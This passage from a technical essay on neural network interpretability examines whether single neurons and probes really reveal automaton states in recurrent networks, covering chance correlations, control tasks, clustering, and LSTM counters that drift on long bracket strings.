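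This arrangement led to the prediction that when one subject-verb pair is nested inside another, the network should get the outer verb right and fail on the inner one. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network must hold the grammatical number of "boy" until "knows" and that of "farmer" until "watches". If the few long-range neurons are already holding the number of "boy", the network has no reliable way to store the number of "farmer".

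Lakretz and colleagues found that the network did better than chance on the outer verb but did worse than chance on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number. The 61 Italian speakers who took a similar test also made more errors on the inner verb, but stayed above chance.

The agreement rule applies at any depth of nesting, so this network had not fully learned it. It behaved more like a system that can store only one grammatical number at a time. The successful prediction is better evidence of what the number neurons do than the results of removing them, because it concerned sentences that were not used to find them. It also shows that a neuron can track a rule's variable very well in a network that has learned only part of the rule.

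### The best of 1,300 neurons by chance

Lakretz and colleagues had hundreds of sentences per test and a very large effect, but a plot of one well-chosen neuron often has neither. Suppose a researcher runs 40 strings through a network with 1,300 neurons, records each neuron once per string and computes each neuron's correlation with some variable. Suppose also that the neurons are unrelated to the variable and independent of one another.

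The correlation for a single unrelated neuron varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√39, or about 0.16. It lies beyond 0.5, in either direction, for about one neuron in 1,000. Among 1,300 neurons the researcher should therefore expect 1.3 of them to do this well, and the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.999¹³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73

By chance alone, the best correlation will typically be about 0.52. On a plot, that neuron would look like one that really tracks the variable, but noisily. About 65 neurons would also pass the usual 5 per cent significance test, which requires a correlation of 0.31. More strings reduce the best chance correlation, to about 0.17 with 400 strings and about 0.05 with 4,000.

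*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a real example. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis detected responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon's brain. The paper analyzed an untrained transformer with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several of the transformer's internal measurements correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests should remove such correlations. In the example with 1,300 neurons and 40 strings, the standard correction would raise the required correlation from 0.31 to about 0.60.

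Another remedy is to choose the neuron on one set of strings and test it on another. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes using the same data for both steps as circular analysis, or "double dipping". Only one neuron is tested on the second set, so the ordinary threshold of 0.31 applies, and an unrelated neuron exceeds it one time in 20. The second correlation is also a fair estimate of how closely the neuron follows the variable, whereas the first is too high because the researcher chose the neuron for its high correlation.

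Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied this remedy to seven transformer language models. For each of 67 grammatical patterns, they used 500 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to pick the 1 per cent of neurons that responded most differently to the two. They then removed those neurons and tested the model on 500 other pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they removed a random 1 per cent. The drop from removing the selected neurons ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another.

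The choice of neurons was also fairly stable. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues picked neurons separately on each half of the sentences, the two selections overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent, depending on the pattern. But removing the neurons did not do the most damage in the patterns where the choice was most stable. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, similarly found that in multilingual transformers the neurons most useful to a probe were not always those the model relied on most.

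The strings have to be kept whole when they are separated. A recurrent network carries its hidden state forward, so a neuron's values at neighbouring symbols tend to be similar, and 40 strings of 50 symbols may provide far fewer than 2,000 independent observations. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed how serious this can be in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018), a study of brain recordings. A standard test detected 42 per cent of simulated neurons whose firing rates followed the value of one of two actions. It also detected 42 per cent of simulated neurons whose rates drifted at random, with no connection to the task. Without the drift, it would have detected slightly less than 10 per cent of them.

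Testing on new strings also can't rule out that a neuron tracks something correlated with the variable. The number of open phrases tends to rise with position in the sentence, so a neuron that only counted words would seem to track sentence structure on any ordinary set of sentences. Lakretz and colleagues therefore fitted their regression on words from every combination of six positions and six depths.

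### Networks trained to have clean neurons

Researchers can also make clean neurons more likely. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained Elman networks with 20 neurons and added random noise to each neuron's input before applying tanh. A neuron with an input of 0.5 has an activation of 0.46, and noise of −1 would flip it to −0.46. With an input of 3, the same noise moves the activation only from 0.995 to 0.964. Training therefore pushes the neurons the network uses towards +1 or −1, where noise has little effect. A separate penalty on large weights keeps unneeded neurons near zero.

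One task used a small artificial language that forbids an odd run of b's after an odd run of a's. In the trained network, only four of the 20 neurons were active, each close to +1 or −1. Together they formed eight patterns, and each input symbol always took a given pattern to the same next pattern. Merging equivalent patterns gave the smallest automaton for the task, which has five states. In another network, trained to add numbers in base 4, only one neuron fed back into the recurrent layer, so it must have held the carry.

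These networks also met much of what premise 3 requires. On two tasks, Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained networks on strings of at most 100 symbols and tested them on strings of a million, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. When they disturbed the hidden state, it returned to the expected pattern within a few steps. This evidence, rather than the clean appearance of the neurons, supports calling the patterns states. Even in these networks, no neuron was a state by itself, because it took four neurons to specify one.

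The result doesn't apply to ordinary training, because the noise was added to produce this kind of code. In a comparison network trained without noise, a typical neuron took values across the whole range from −1 to 1.

### A 16-neuron network that nobody has fully explained

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, as a challenge to other researchers. One is a recurrent network with 16 neurons and 432 weights that takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. It is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Anyone can inspect all of its weights and activations.

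Some of its neurons have a simple reading. Neuron 2 holds approximately the largest number so far, not counting the latest one and never below zero. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, or zero if it does not. Writing max(0, z) for a function that replaces negative values with zero, their updates are roughly

- neuron 2: max(0, n₂ + n₄)
- neuron 4: max(0, x − n₂ − n₄)

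where x is the new number and n₂ and n₄ are the old values. If the inputs are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8, neuron 2 goes through 0, 0.5 and 1.2, while neuron 4 goes through 0.5, 0.7 and 0. Three more neurons compare the latest number with a maximum, and two of these leave out one earlier number when they compute it.

That accounts for five neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections to the rest of the network, and ARC could not find equally simple explanations for them. The five explanations are approximate, and they are less accurate for the more complex neurons. The researchers used the same ideas to design a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, but it needs 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it.

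ARC deliberately sets a high standard for an explanation. The explanation must give an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without running examples, that is as good as the estimate from running examples with the same amount of computation. For a network with two neurons and ten weights, the researchers derived an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They could not do this for the 16-neuron network. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still presented the models in this collection as uninterpreted.

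The task involves real numbers, so the network is not a candidate for a finite automaton. But the example shows that most of a very small network may remain unexplained even when researchers have access to every neuron and a good interpretation of several. The other 11 neurons lack a simple interpretation but may still have structure, since the network needs some method to be right 95 per cent of the time.

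### An exact state in two messy neurons

A clean neuron that keeps tracking its variable on new strings establishes premise 1 for that network. If removing the neuron also changes the relevant answers, that gives some support to premise 4. The absence of such neurons is much weaker evidence, because the internal claim does not require the variable to be encoded in a single neuron.

Suppose an LSTM stores a state s, which is +1 or −1, and an unrelated quantity u, which is +3 or −3. One memory cell holds s + u and another holds s − u.

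| s | u | First cell | Second cell | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | 4 | −2 | +1 |
| +1 | −3 | −2 | 4 | +1 |
| −1 | +3 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | 2 | −1 |

If all four combinations are equally common, each cell has a correlation of only 1/√10, or about 0.32, with the state. In a search through 1,300 neurons on 40 strings, both cells would rank well below the best unrelated neuron. Yet their average is always exactly s. The scatter in each cell comes from the other quantity that the same cells store, not from measurement noise or a graded memory. A probe that can combine neurons would recover the state without error, even though a researcher who reads one neuron at a time would miss it.

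## What an imperfect probing accuracy shows

A probe that combines neurons avoids the main weakness of reading them one at a time, but on real networks it rarely scores 100 per cent. Suppose a linear probe correctly identifies the parity state for 95 per cent of test strings. According to Premise 2, the errors on the other 5 per cent are measurement noise. They could also occur because the network stores something other than parity, or because it stores parity and sometimes gets it wrong. At least six causes can keep a score below 100 per cent, and only some are measurement faults.

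| Cause of the errors | Could the network still have exact states? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few test items | Yes | Test more strings |
| A probe too weak for the code | Yes | Try a more flexible probe |
| Information spread over many neurons | Yes | Use every neuron and more training data for the probe |
| Labels that divide the states differently from the network | Yes, but perhaps those of another machine | Try finer and coarser labels |
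| A graded code | No | Follow the score over later steps |
| Real errors by the network | Not on those strings | Compare the probe's mistakes with the network's |

On 200 test items, a score of 85 per cent has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or 2.5 points, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 90 per cent. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of 1.5 per cent, because a probe with that rate would make no mistakes on 200 items about one time in 20. Both calculations require the items to be independent, and hidden states from neighbouring steps of the same string are not.

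### Codes that a probe cannot read

Suppose a network tracks the number of 1s modulo 4 and places the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order at the corners of a square. The corner determines the parity exactly, since 0 and 2 are even. But the two even corners are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the odd ones. If all four corners are equally common, a linear probe for parity can't score more than 75 per cent. A non-linear probe would score 100 per cent, and so would a linear probe for the count modulo 4.

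In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a real code that linear tools miss. They trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 neurons, got at least 95 per cent of sequences entirely right. These networks stored the symbols along shared directions at different scales, so that the size of a symbol's contribution encoded its position, instead of giving each position its own subspace.

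The researchers tried to replace single symbols in the hidden state by exchanging linear subspaces. This worked 91 and 100 per cent of the time in the networks with 512 and 1,024 neurons, but the smallest networks almost never produced the intended sequence. A replacement designed for the code of scales worked 83 and 87 per cent of the time in the smallest ones. A researcher with only linear tools might have concluded that the small networks did not store the symbols separately. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where a representation can affect behaviour even if the probes tried so far cannot decode it.

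A probe can also have low accuracy when the code is linear but spread thinly across many neurons. Suppose each of 400 neurons shifts by +0.1 or −0.1 with the state, and each has independent noise, unrelated to the state, with a standard deviation of 1. Predicting the state from one neuron is then correct only 54 per cent of the time. Accuracy rises to 62 per cent with the average of ten neurons and 98 per cent with the average of all 400. A probe also has to estimate a weight for each neuron, so with only 200 training examples its accuracy will probably be well below 98 per cent.

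### How often a parity network can be wrong

For parity, the network's own accuracy limits how many of the probe's errors can be real. Let p be the chance that the network updates its stored state wrongly at any one step, either by flipping it on a 0 or by failing to flip it on a 1. The state is right after the next step if it was right and the update was correct, or if it was wrong and a second error cancelled the first. If c(n) is the chance that the state is right after n steps, then

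c(n+1) = (1 − p) c(n) + p (1 − c(n))

Starting from c(0) = 1, this gives

c(n) = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

| Wrong updates per step | State right after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 5% | 50.3% |
| 1% | 68.2% |
| 0.1% | 95.2% |
| 0.02% | 99.0% |

If a network made errors on 5 per cent of steps, its answers would be no better than chance by step 50. A network that answers correctly 99 per cent of the time at step 50 can make errors on only about 0.02 per cent of steps. If a probe scores 95 per cent on that network at step 50, at most one of the five missing percentage points can come from the network being in a wrong state, and the rest come from the probe.

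This conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that the network reads its answer from the state the probe measures. Suppose the network stores parity in two places, reads its answer from the first and refreshes the second from the first at every step. The second copy could be wrong 5 per cent of the time without reducing the network's accuracy, because its errors would never accumulate. A probe on that copy would detect real errors in a variable that doesn't affect the answer. Testing the assumption requires an interchange intervention.

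Both measurements must also use the same kind of strings, since a network may be 99 per cent accurate on random strings and much worse on long runs of 1s. The errors have to be independent only when the formula is used to convert the accuracy at step 50 into a rate per step. If the network simply outputs its stored state as the answer, the answer and the state are wrong on exactly the same strings, whatever pattern the errors follow.

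Parity is an unusually good task for this argument because no input symbol reveals the correct state, so a network that stores only one copy of the state cannot detect an error in it. In the quotation task, a closing mark puts the neuron into the right state whatever came before. A network could therefore store the wrong state fairly often and still give mostly correct answers, so its accuracy would be weaker evidence of how reliable the stored state is.

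### Drift that parity answers do not reveal

The formula describes sudden flips. A graded memory such as the integrator drifts instead, and its answers stay correct until it crosses the output boundary. High accuracy at step 50 therefore doesn't show that the memory is discrete.

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) studies this kind of drift in affine networks, which update the hidden state by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a vector. The matrix and vector may depend on the input symbol but not on the hidden state. Many of the linear recurrent layers in current language models are affine in this sense.

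The string 11 should leave parity unchanged. In an affine network, the combined effect of the two symbols has the form F(h) = Ah + b. Suppose F returns the hidden states c₀ (even) and c₁ (odd) exactly to themselves. Subtracting F(c₀) = c₀ from F(c₁) = c₁ gives

A(c₁ − c₀) = c₁ − c₀

An error along the line between the two states therefore keeps its original size, so the network cannot hold both states fixed and also shrink errors between them. A tanh network can do both because the slope of its update changes between regions, as in the quotation neuron.

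To measure drift, Chung and colleagues divided the average spread of hidden states around the mean for their automaton state by the smallest distance between two such means. They measured both as the network's output layer reads them. On a task that required tracking the order of three objects, the ratio stayed below 0.5 in tanh networks, but in the affine networks it started above 0.5 or eventually rose above it. Accuracy typically fell below 90 per cent when the ratio was near 1. The step at which the ratio passed 0.5 predicted fairly well how long a network would remain accurate, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales.

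A probe score of 95 per cent at step 50 is easier to interpret alongside the scores at steps 100 and 500. A constant score suggests a fixed fault in how the probe reads the network's state. A steady fall suggests that the network is losing the distinction, although a probe trained only on early steps can also fail because the network encodes the distinction differently at later steps.

Parity is a poor task for detecting drift. A 1 in the input turns an error of δ into −δ and the next 1 turns it back, so the network can keep giving correct answers without ever correcting the error. One affine model, Negative Mamba, stayed above 90 per cent accuracy on parity up to 1,000 symbols, the longest strings tested, but no further than 200 symbols when it had to count modulo 6 or track three objects. These are the best results from several seeds and settings.

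Two representations with the same probe score can also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added increasing noise to the hidden states of transformers until a probe's accuracy fell below 60 per cent. Three versions of one model had nearly equal peak probe accuracies, between 74 and 75 per cent, but the version trained on repeated moral statements tolerated less noise than the other two. These results bear on recurrent networks only by analogy. Comparisons between layers need care, since a fixed amount of noise matters less where activations are larger. The method measures how well a probe's reading survives noise, whereas premise 3 depends on whether the network's later updates remove the noise.

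A graded code can also fade instead of drifting. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) describes a linear network that holds a probability for each possible state. If each step scales the stored vector by 0.9, its length falls to less than 0.00003 of the original after 100 steps. The vector may still point in the right direction, but a probe trained on early steps would detect almost no signal at the scale it was trained on. The network needs a separate reset to restore the vector to full length.

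Sometimes a readout fails although training has produced the right transitions. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, trained linear recurrent networks on strings of 32 symbols, with a linear readout that named the automaton's state at every step. Their update was

h(t) = R(x(t)) h(t−1) + b(x(t))

where R reflects the hidden state and so preserves its length. On parity, the readout was perfect at position 32 and no better than guessing at position 512. Howe then set b to zero in the trained networks, without retraining them. All five parity networks became accurate at position 512, as did 13 of 15 networks on three harder tasks.

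Because the update is linear, the hidden state is the sum of the starting vector after all the reflections, which followed the automaton exactly, and everything b has added since, which eventually overwhelmed the readout. The unaltered networks give wrong outputs on long strings, so by the definition of state equivalence they do not have the parity states there. But the failed readout did not show that training had missed the rule, because the reflections still followed the automaton. Howe's repair was less successful in parity networks with more reflections per step than the task needs, working for only one or two seeds out of five.

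### High scores without a rule

A probe's score can also overstate what the network has learned. If 90 per cent of the characters in a text lie outside quotation marks, a probe that always answers "closed" scores 90 per cent. A probe can also score well by relying on recent symbols. In the grammar that Cleeremans and colleagues used, the last two letters determine the node, so a probe can identify the node perfectly from any network that retains those letters. To control for this, researchers can train the same probe directly on the last few symbols, without the network. Only the part of the score above that baseline suggests a longer memory.

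An untrained network often provides this short memory already, as Kolen's clusters showed. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built working predictors from such clusters in untrained networks with the usual small starting weights. A researcher should therefore run the probe on the same network before training, preferably from several random starts, and report how much training adds.

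A flexible probe can also compute the state itself. If the hidden state only retains the last five symbols, a non-linear probe can learn the parity of every five-symbol string, even though the network has never computed it. A linear probe is much more limited. One that thresholds the number of 1s, for example, classifies at most 22 of the 32 strings correctly, or 69 per cent. On parity, 95 per cent accuracy from a linear probe can therefore be better evidence than 99 per cent from a flexible one. But a linear probe would miss the square code described above, so using a simpler probe does not solve the problem in general.

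### The control tasks of Hewitt and Liang

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read a sentence in both directions, and trained probes to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurred. ELMo could not have learned these random tags in training, so the probe had to memorise them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

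| Hidden states and probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained layer 1, linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Trained layer 1, probe with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Trained layer 1, probe with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Trained layer 2, linear probe | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM, linear probe | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

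The large non-linear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags, but it also learned 93 per cent of the random ones. Its high score is therefore weak evidence about the network. The usual way to restrain a probe was dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, but this did not reliably help. Shrinking the probe to ten hidden neurons did help, with almost no loss of accuracy.

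Although the untrained LSTM came within 0.3 points of the second trained layer, the random tags were about ten points harder to learn from the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the untrained network relied more on word identity, while those on the second layer used properties that had emerged in training. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a simple probe scored 79.9 per cent on the untrained network and 89.7 per cent on the first trained layer.

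In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need a baseline, but objected that the random tags in control tasks do not behave like language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. They proposed a different kind of control. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), Zhu and Rudzicz showed that the two approaches have the same error apart from irrelevant terms, and found that both lead to largely the same choice of probes.

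A more serious objection is to the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. The tags depend on word identity, which the hidden states contain, so a network that represents words clearly helps the probe to memorise them. Low selectivity may therefore partly reflect a rich representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that learned 74 per cent of the random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

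In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A mapping that the probe has to memorise word by word takes many bits, even if the probe eventually gets it right. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), accuracy at one layer was 97.5 per cent on a real task and 91.9 per cent on its control, but the labels took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control. This measure is also less sensitive to the probe's settings. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the way to check a probe's accuracy.

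The method needs some adapting for small automata. The parity task has only two input symbols, so a random label for each would be trivial to learn. A closer equivalent would be to give a random label to each of the 64 possible six-symbol endings. A probe that learned those labels well could also have computed the parity of recent symbols by itself.

Shuffling labels is a weaker control. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), which probes models of simulated physical systems, compares each probe with one trained on shuffled targets and keeps whole episodes together when splitting the data. The shuffled probe shows the error to expect when the input carries no information about the target. But shuffling leaves no consistent rule to memorise, so this control cannot show whether the real probe learned such a rule.

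### When the labels do not fit the network's states

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) looked for the states of a known automaton in recurrent networks trained on about 500 regular languages. The smallest automata for these languages had up to 14 states. The researchers trained each network on 1,000 examples to accept or reject strings, then trained probes to predict the automaton's state from the network's hidden state. The probes' accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the automata grew. Non-linear probes did no better than linear ones, so weak probes are a less likely explanation.

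The researchers then merged automaton states, each time combining the two whose merger most improved the probe's accuracy. Merging always makes the task easier, since a probe with only one state to choose scores 100 per cent, so they compared their mergers with random ones. The chosen mergers raised accuracy faster, and usually a few were enough for a high score. In a language of simplified email addresses, the first mergers combined two states that each matched a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address.

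Michalenko and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned a coarser version of the automaton. They also scored transitions by checking whether the merged state decoded after a symbol was the one the rule predicted from the state decoded before it. This score was high after a few mergers. Premise 3 requires this check, but ordinary probing accuracy does not include it.

If the networks did merge those states, they had not fully learned the languages. For any two states in a minimal automaton, some continuation is accepted from one but not the other, so a network that treats them as the same must misjudge some string. The test data may rarely have contained such strings, because the researchers made their negative examples by swapping or shuffling the letters of valid ones. The results therefore suggest that the networks make real errors that rarely show up in testing, and they count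 against describing the networks as the original automaton with measurement noise.

Networks with more training data gave cleaner results. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, trained Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs on 59 regular languages, with 50,000 strings for each. They analysed the 1,350 networks that were at least 80 per cent accurate. Logistic regression, a linear probe, separated about 10,000 hidden states per network by their true automaton state without error in 91 per cent of the networks. Linear discriminant analysis, another linear method, did so in 74 per cent. The study also differed from the earlier one in its languages and network designs, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

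Both methods used the true states as labels. The researchers also tried to find the states without labels, by clustering. With eight clusters for every automaton state, k-means produced clusters that each contained only one true state in 58 per cent of the networks. It did worse with fewer clusters, which suggests that many networks divide one automaton state into several groups. Such networks can still have the automaton's states, because hidden states in different groups can be equivalent.

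Another method, mean shift, found pure clusters in 1,331 of the 1,350 networks. But it sometimes made as many as 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 hidden states. A cluster with one or two members is almost certain to be pure, so this score is very weak evidence about the network.

Muškardin and colleagues also followed three networks during training. As each network became more accurate, its clusters mixed fewer true states, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. This is some evidence that training produced the match between clusters and states, although it doesn't replace a probe on the untrained networks. Their results support premise 2 for many small networks whose rule is known in advance. For a network trained on ordinary text, nobody has a list of true states to check the labels against.

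### Readable information and used information

Even a perfect probing accuracy would not show which neurons are responsible for it or whether the network uses them. Antverg and Belinkov examined these questions separately in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual transformer. They ranked its 768 neurons by several methods, then gave the top-ranked neurons to different probes.

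A probe that modelled each neuron's values as a bell curve sometimes scored higher on randomly chosen neurons, or even on the lowest-ranked ones, than a linear probe did on the neurons it ranked highest. The bell-curve probe was also less selective, so part of its advantage probably came from memorising words. A high score on a chosen set of neurons can therefore come from a good probe even when the ranking is bad.

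Antverg and Belinkov's simplest method ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between labels, such as masculine and feminine. This ranking usually gave lower probe scores than the others, but it was usually the most effective when they shifted the chosen neurons towards the average for another label. In one layer, shifting 50 neurons changed 37 per cent of the Spanish words they tested to the same word in the other gender. Setting those 50 neurons to zero never had that effect.

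Elazar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 with amnesic probing, which removes a property from the hidden state and measures the change in the model's output. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* recounts that they found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much the model depended on it. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions, since removing any part of a hidden state may do some damage.

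## Whether a learned counter is exact on longer inputs

Premise 3 is that the variable takes separate values and follows the rule, even on inputs longer than those in training. The best-known claim of this kind about single neurons is that LSTMs learn to count, based on counter cells, which are neurons whose values rise and fall with a count such as the number of open brackets. Counting is a hard test of the premise because a count has no upper limit, so even a tiny error at each step can eventually produce a wrong answer.

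### How an LSTM can count

An LSTM can store the number of a's minus the number of b's in one entry of its memory cell if its forget and input gates both equal 1 and the candidate value for that entry is +1 for each a and −1 for each b. Weiss and colleagues noted that this only requires each gate to be at the end of its range, and they expected training to reach and maintain those values fairly easily.

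A GRU has one gate, z, in place of the LSTM's two:

h(t) = z(t) × h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) × (new value)

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) cannot keep all of its old value and also add to it, because setting the gate z to 1 keeps the old value but removes the new term. It could imitate counting over a limited range, but only by holding its gates at precise intermediate values. Recurrent networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, have no upper limit on their values and can count without gates.

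### The evidence from 2018 and 2019

Weiss and colleagues trained networks with ten neurons on aⁿbⁿ and on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which needs two counters. Their test strings included near misses, in which the length of each run differed from n by up to two.

| Network and language | Largest n in training | Correct up to | Accuracy on random test strings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, aⁿbⁿ | 100 | n = 256 | 100 |
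| GRU, aⁿbⁿ | 100 | n = 38 | 87.0 |
| LSTM, aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 50 | n = 100 | 98.6 |
| GRU, aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 50 | below n = 10 | 86.9 |

Beyond n = 256, the LSTM rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted strings with one b too many. A counter that ends slightly too high would do this, because it needs an extra b to get back to zero. Weiss and colleagues explained that the gates were not fully at the ends of their range, so the cell might go up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. They still held that the LSTM had learned "the essence of the counting based solution".

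A counter for aⁿbⁿ only has to rise and then fall, but a counter for balanced brackets such as (())() may have to switch between the two any number of times. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained networks with three neurons on 10,000 balanced strings of 2 to 50 brackets. After each bracket, the network had to predict whether a closing bracket could come next, which is the case whenever the count is above zero. They scored a string as correct only if every prediction was right.

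On 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 brackets, nine of ten LSTMs made no mistakes and the tenth got one string wrong. The median GRU got 84 per cent of the strings right, and the median Elman network got 7 per cent. A single-neuron LSTM could also learn the task. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can perform "unbounded dynamic counting", although they tested no strings longer than 100 brackets.

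They supported the claim with plots. In a harder task with six kinds of bracket, each counted separately, six of the eight memory cells in one LSTM moved almost in parallel with the six true counts. Yet none of the ten LSTMs trained on that task was perfect on the longer strings, which were at most twice the training length, so the plotted network must have made some mistakes on them. The best of the ten got 99.72 per cent right.

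### A counter that looks perfect and fails

Suppose a cell adds 1.00 for each opening bracket and subtracts 0.98 for each closing one, and the network reports an open bracket whenever the cell is above 0.5. Each completed pair then leaves 0.02 in the cell.

| Pairs of brackets | Cell after the last bracket | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | All closed |
| 20 | 0.40 | All closed |
| 25 | 0.50 | All closed, but on the threshold |
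| 26 | 0.52 | A bracket is still open |
| 100 | 2.00 | A bracket is still open |

If the training strings have at most 20 pairs, the network gets all of them right but gets every balanced string with more than 25 pairs wrong. A plot of the cell's value would not show this failure. On a string of 20 opening brackets followed by 20 closing ones, the cell climbs to 20 and comes back down to 0.4, only 2 per cent of the plot's height. The cell's correlation with the true count is above 0.999.

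More generally, if each pair leaves an error of δ, the cell stays correct for about 0.5/δ pairs. Passing a test with N pairs therefore shows that δ is no larger than 0.5/N. The longest strings in the 2019 test had 50 pairs, so such a cell would have passed with any δ up to 0.01. For the LSTM that failed after n = 256, a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 would imply a δ of about 0.002.

### Failure on strings of 1,000 brackets

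El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the bracket experiment with single-neuron networks and added a test on 100 strings of 1,000 brackets. They trained ten LSTMs and ten GRUs. Many ReLU networks did not learn the task at all, so they trained 30 of them and kept the best ten.

| Network | Average accuracy, 52–100 brackets (%) | Range (%) | Average position of first error, 1,000 brackets | Earliest average for one network |
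|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 99.8–100 | 917 | 802 |
| ReLU | 74.2 | 33.5–100 | 872 | 543 |
| GRU | 92.5 | 90.7–95.6 | 473 | 435 |

No LSTM got any of the long strings right. The best network, a ReLU network, got 4 per cent of them right, although ReLU networks varied far more and were worse on average.

The late first errors are weaker evidence than they may seem that the LSTMs counted correctly for some 900 brackets. *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) reports that in strings of this type and length the count is zero at only 0.2 per cent of positions, or about two per string. At all other positions the correct answer is that a bracket is open, and even a badly drifting counter will give that answer as long as it is well above zero.

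The 2022 study examined how the networks failed by testing them on strings that begin with 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. Most LSTMs failed shortly before position 1,000 because the cell had returned to zero too early. An LSTM's forget gate f only approaches 1, and in a brief inspection the researchers found few networks in which any gate was close enough to treat as 1. If f is slightly below 1, the cell loses a fixed share of its value at every step, so it loses more when the count is high.

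The next table shows this for f = 0.999 and otherwise perfect steps of +1 and −1. If the error falls below −0.5, the network reports that all brackets are closed when one is still open.

| String | Brackets | Cell after the last bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 500 separate pairs,()() and so on | 1,000 | −0.32 |
| 20 nested pairs | 40 | −0.39 |
| 23 nested pairs | 46 | −0.52 |
| 500 nested pairs | 1,000 | −155 |

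This cell handles the 1,000-bracket string in the first row correctly but fails on the 46-bracket string in the third. For nested strings that are not too long, the error grows roughly with the square of the depth. The length of a test string is therefore a poor measure of how difficult it is for a counter.

El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues found a similar effect in trained networks. They trained some ReLU networks on strings with many surplus closing brackets, which a correct counter ignores when it is already at zero. Five of these networks, trained from random weights with the squared-error loss, learned the task and then got every string of this kind right at a length of 1,000, where the count peaked at 7.4 on average. They got an average of only 3.2 per cent right on balanced strings of the same length, where the count peaked at 56 on average.

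According to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), linear recurrent models that can shrink or preserve parts of their hidden state, but not reverse their sign, cannot count modulo any number. These include some of the models whose drift Chung and colleagues studied.

### The exact weights of a one-neuron counter

For a single ReLU neuron, El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues worked out exactly which weights count correctly. The neuron's update is

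- after an opening bracket: h(t) = max(0, a + U × h(t−1))
- after a closing bracket: h(t) = max(0, b + U × h(t−1))

They proved that it counts correctly on strings of every length if and only if a > 0, b = −a and U = 1.

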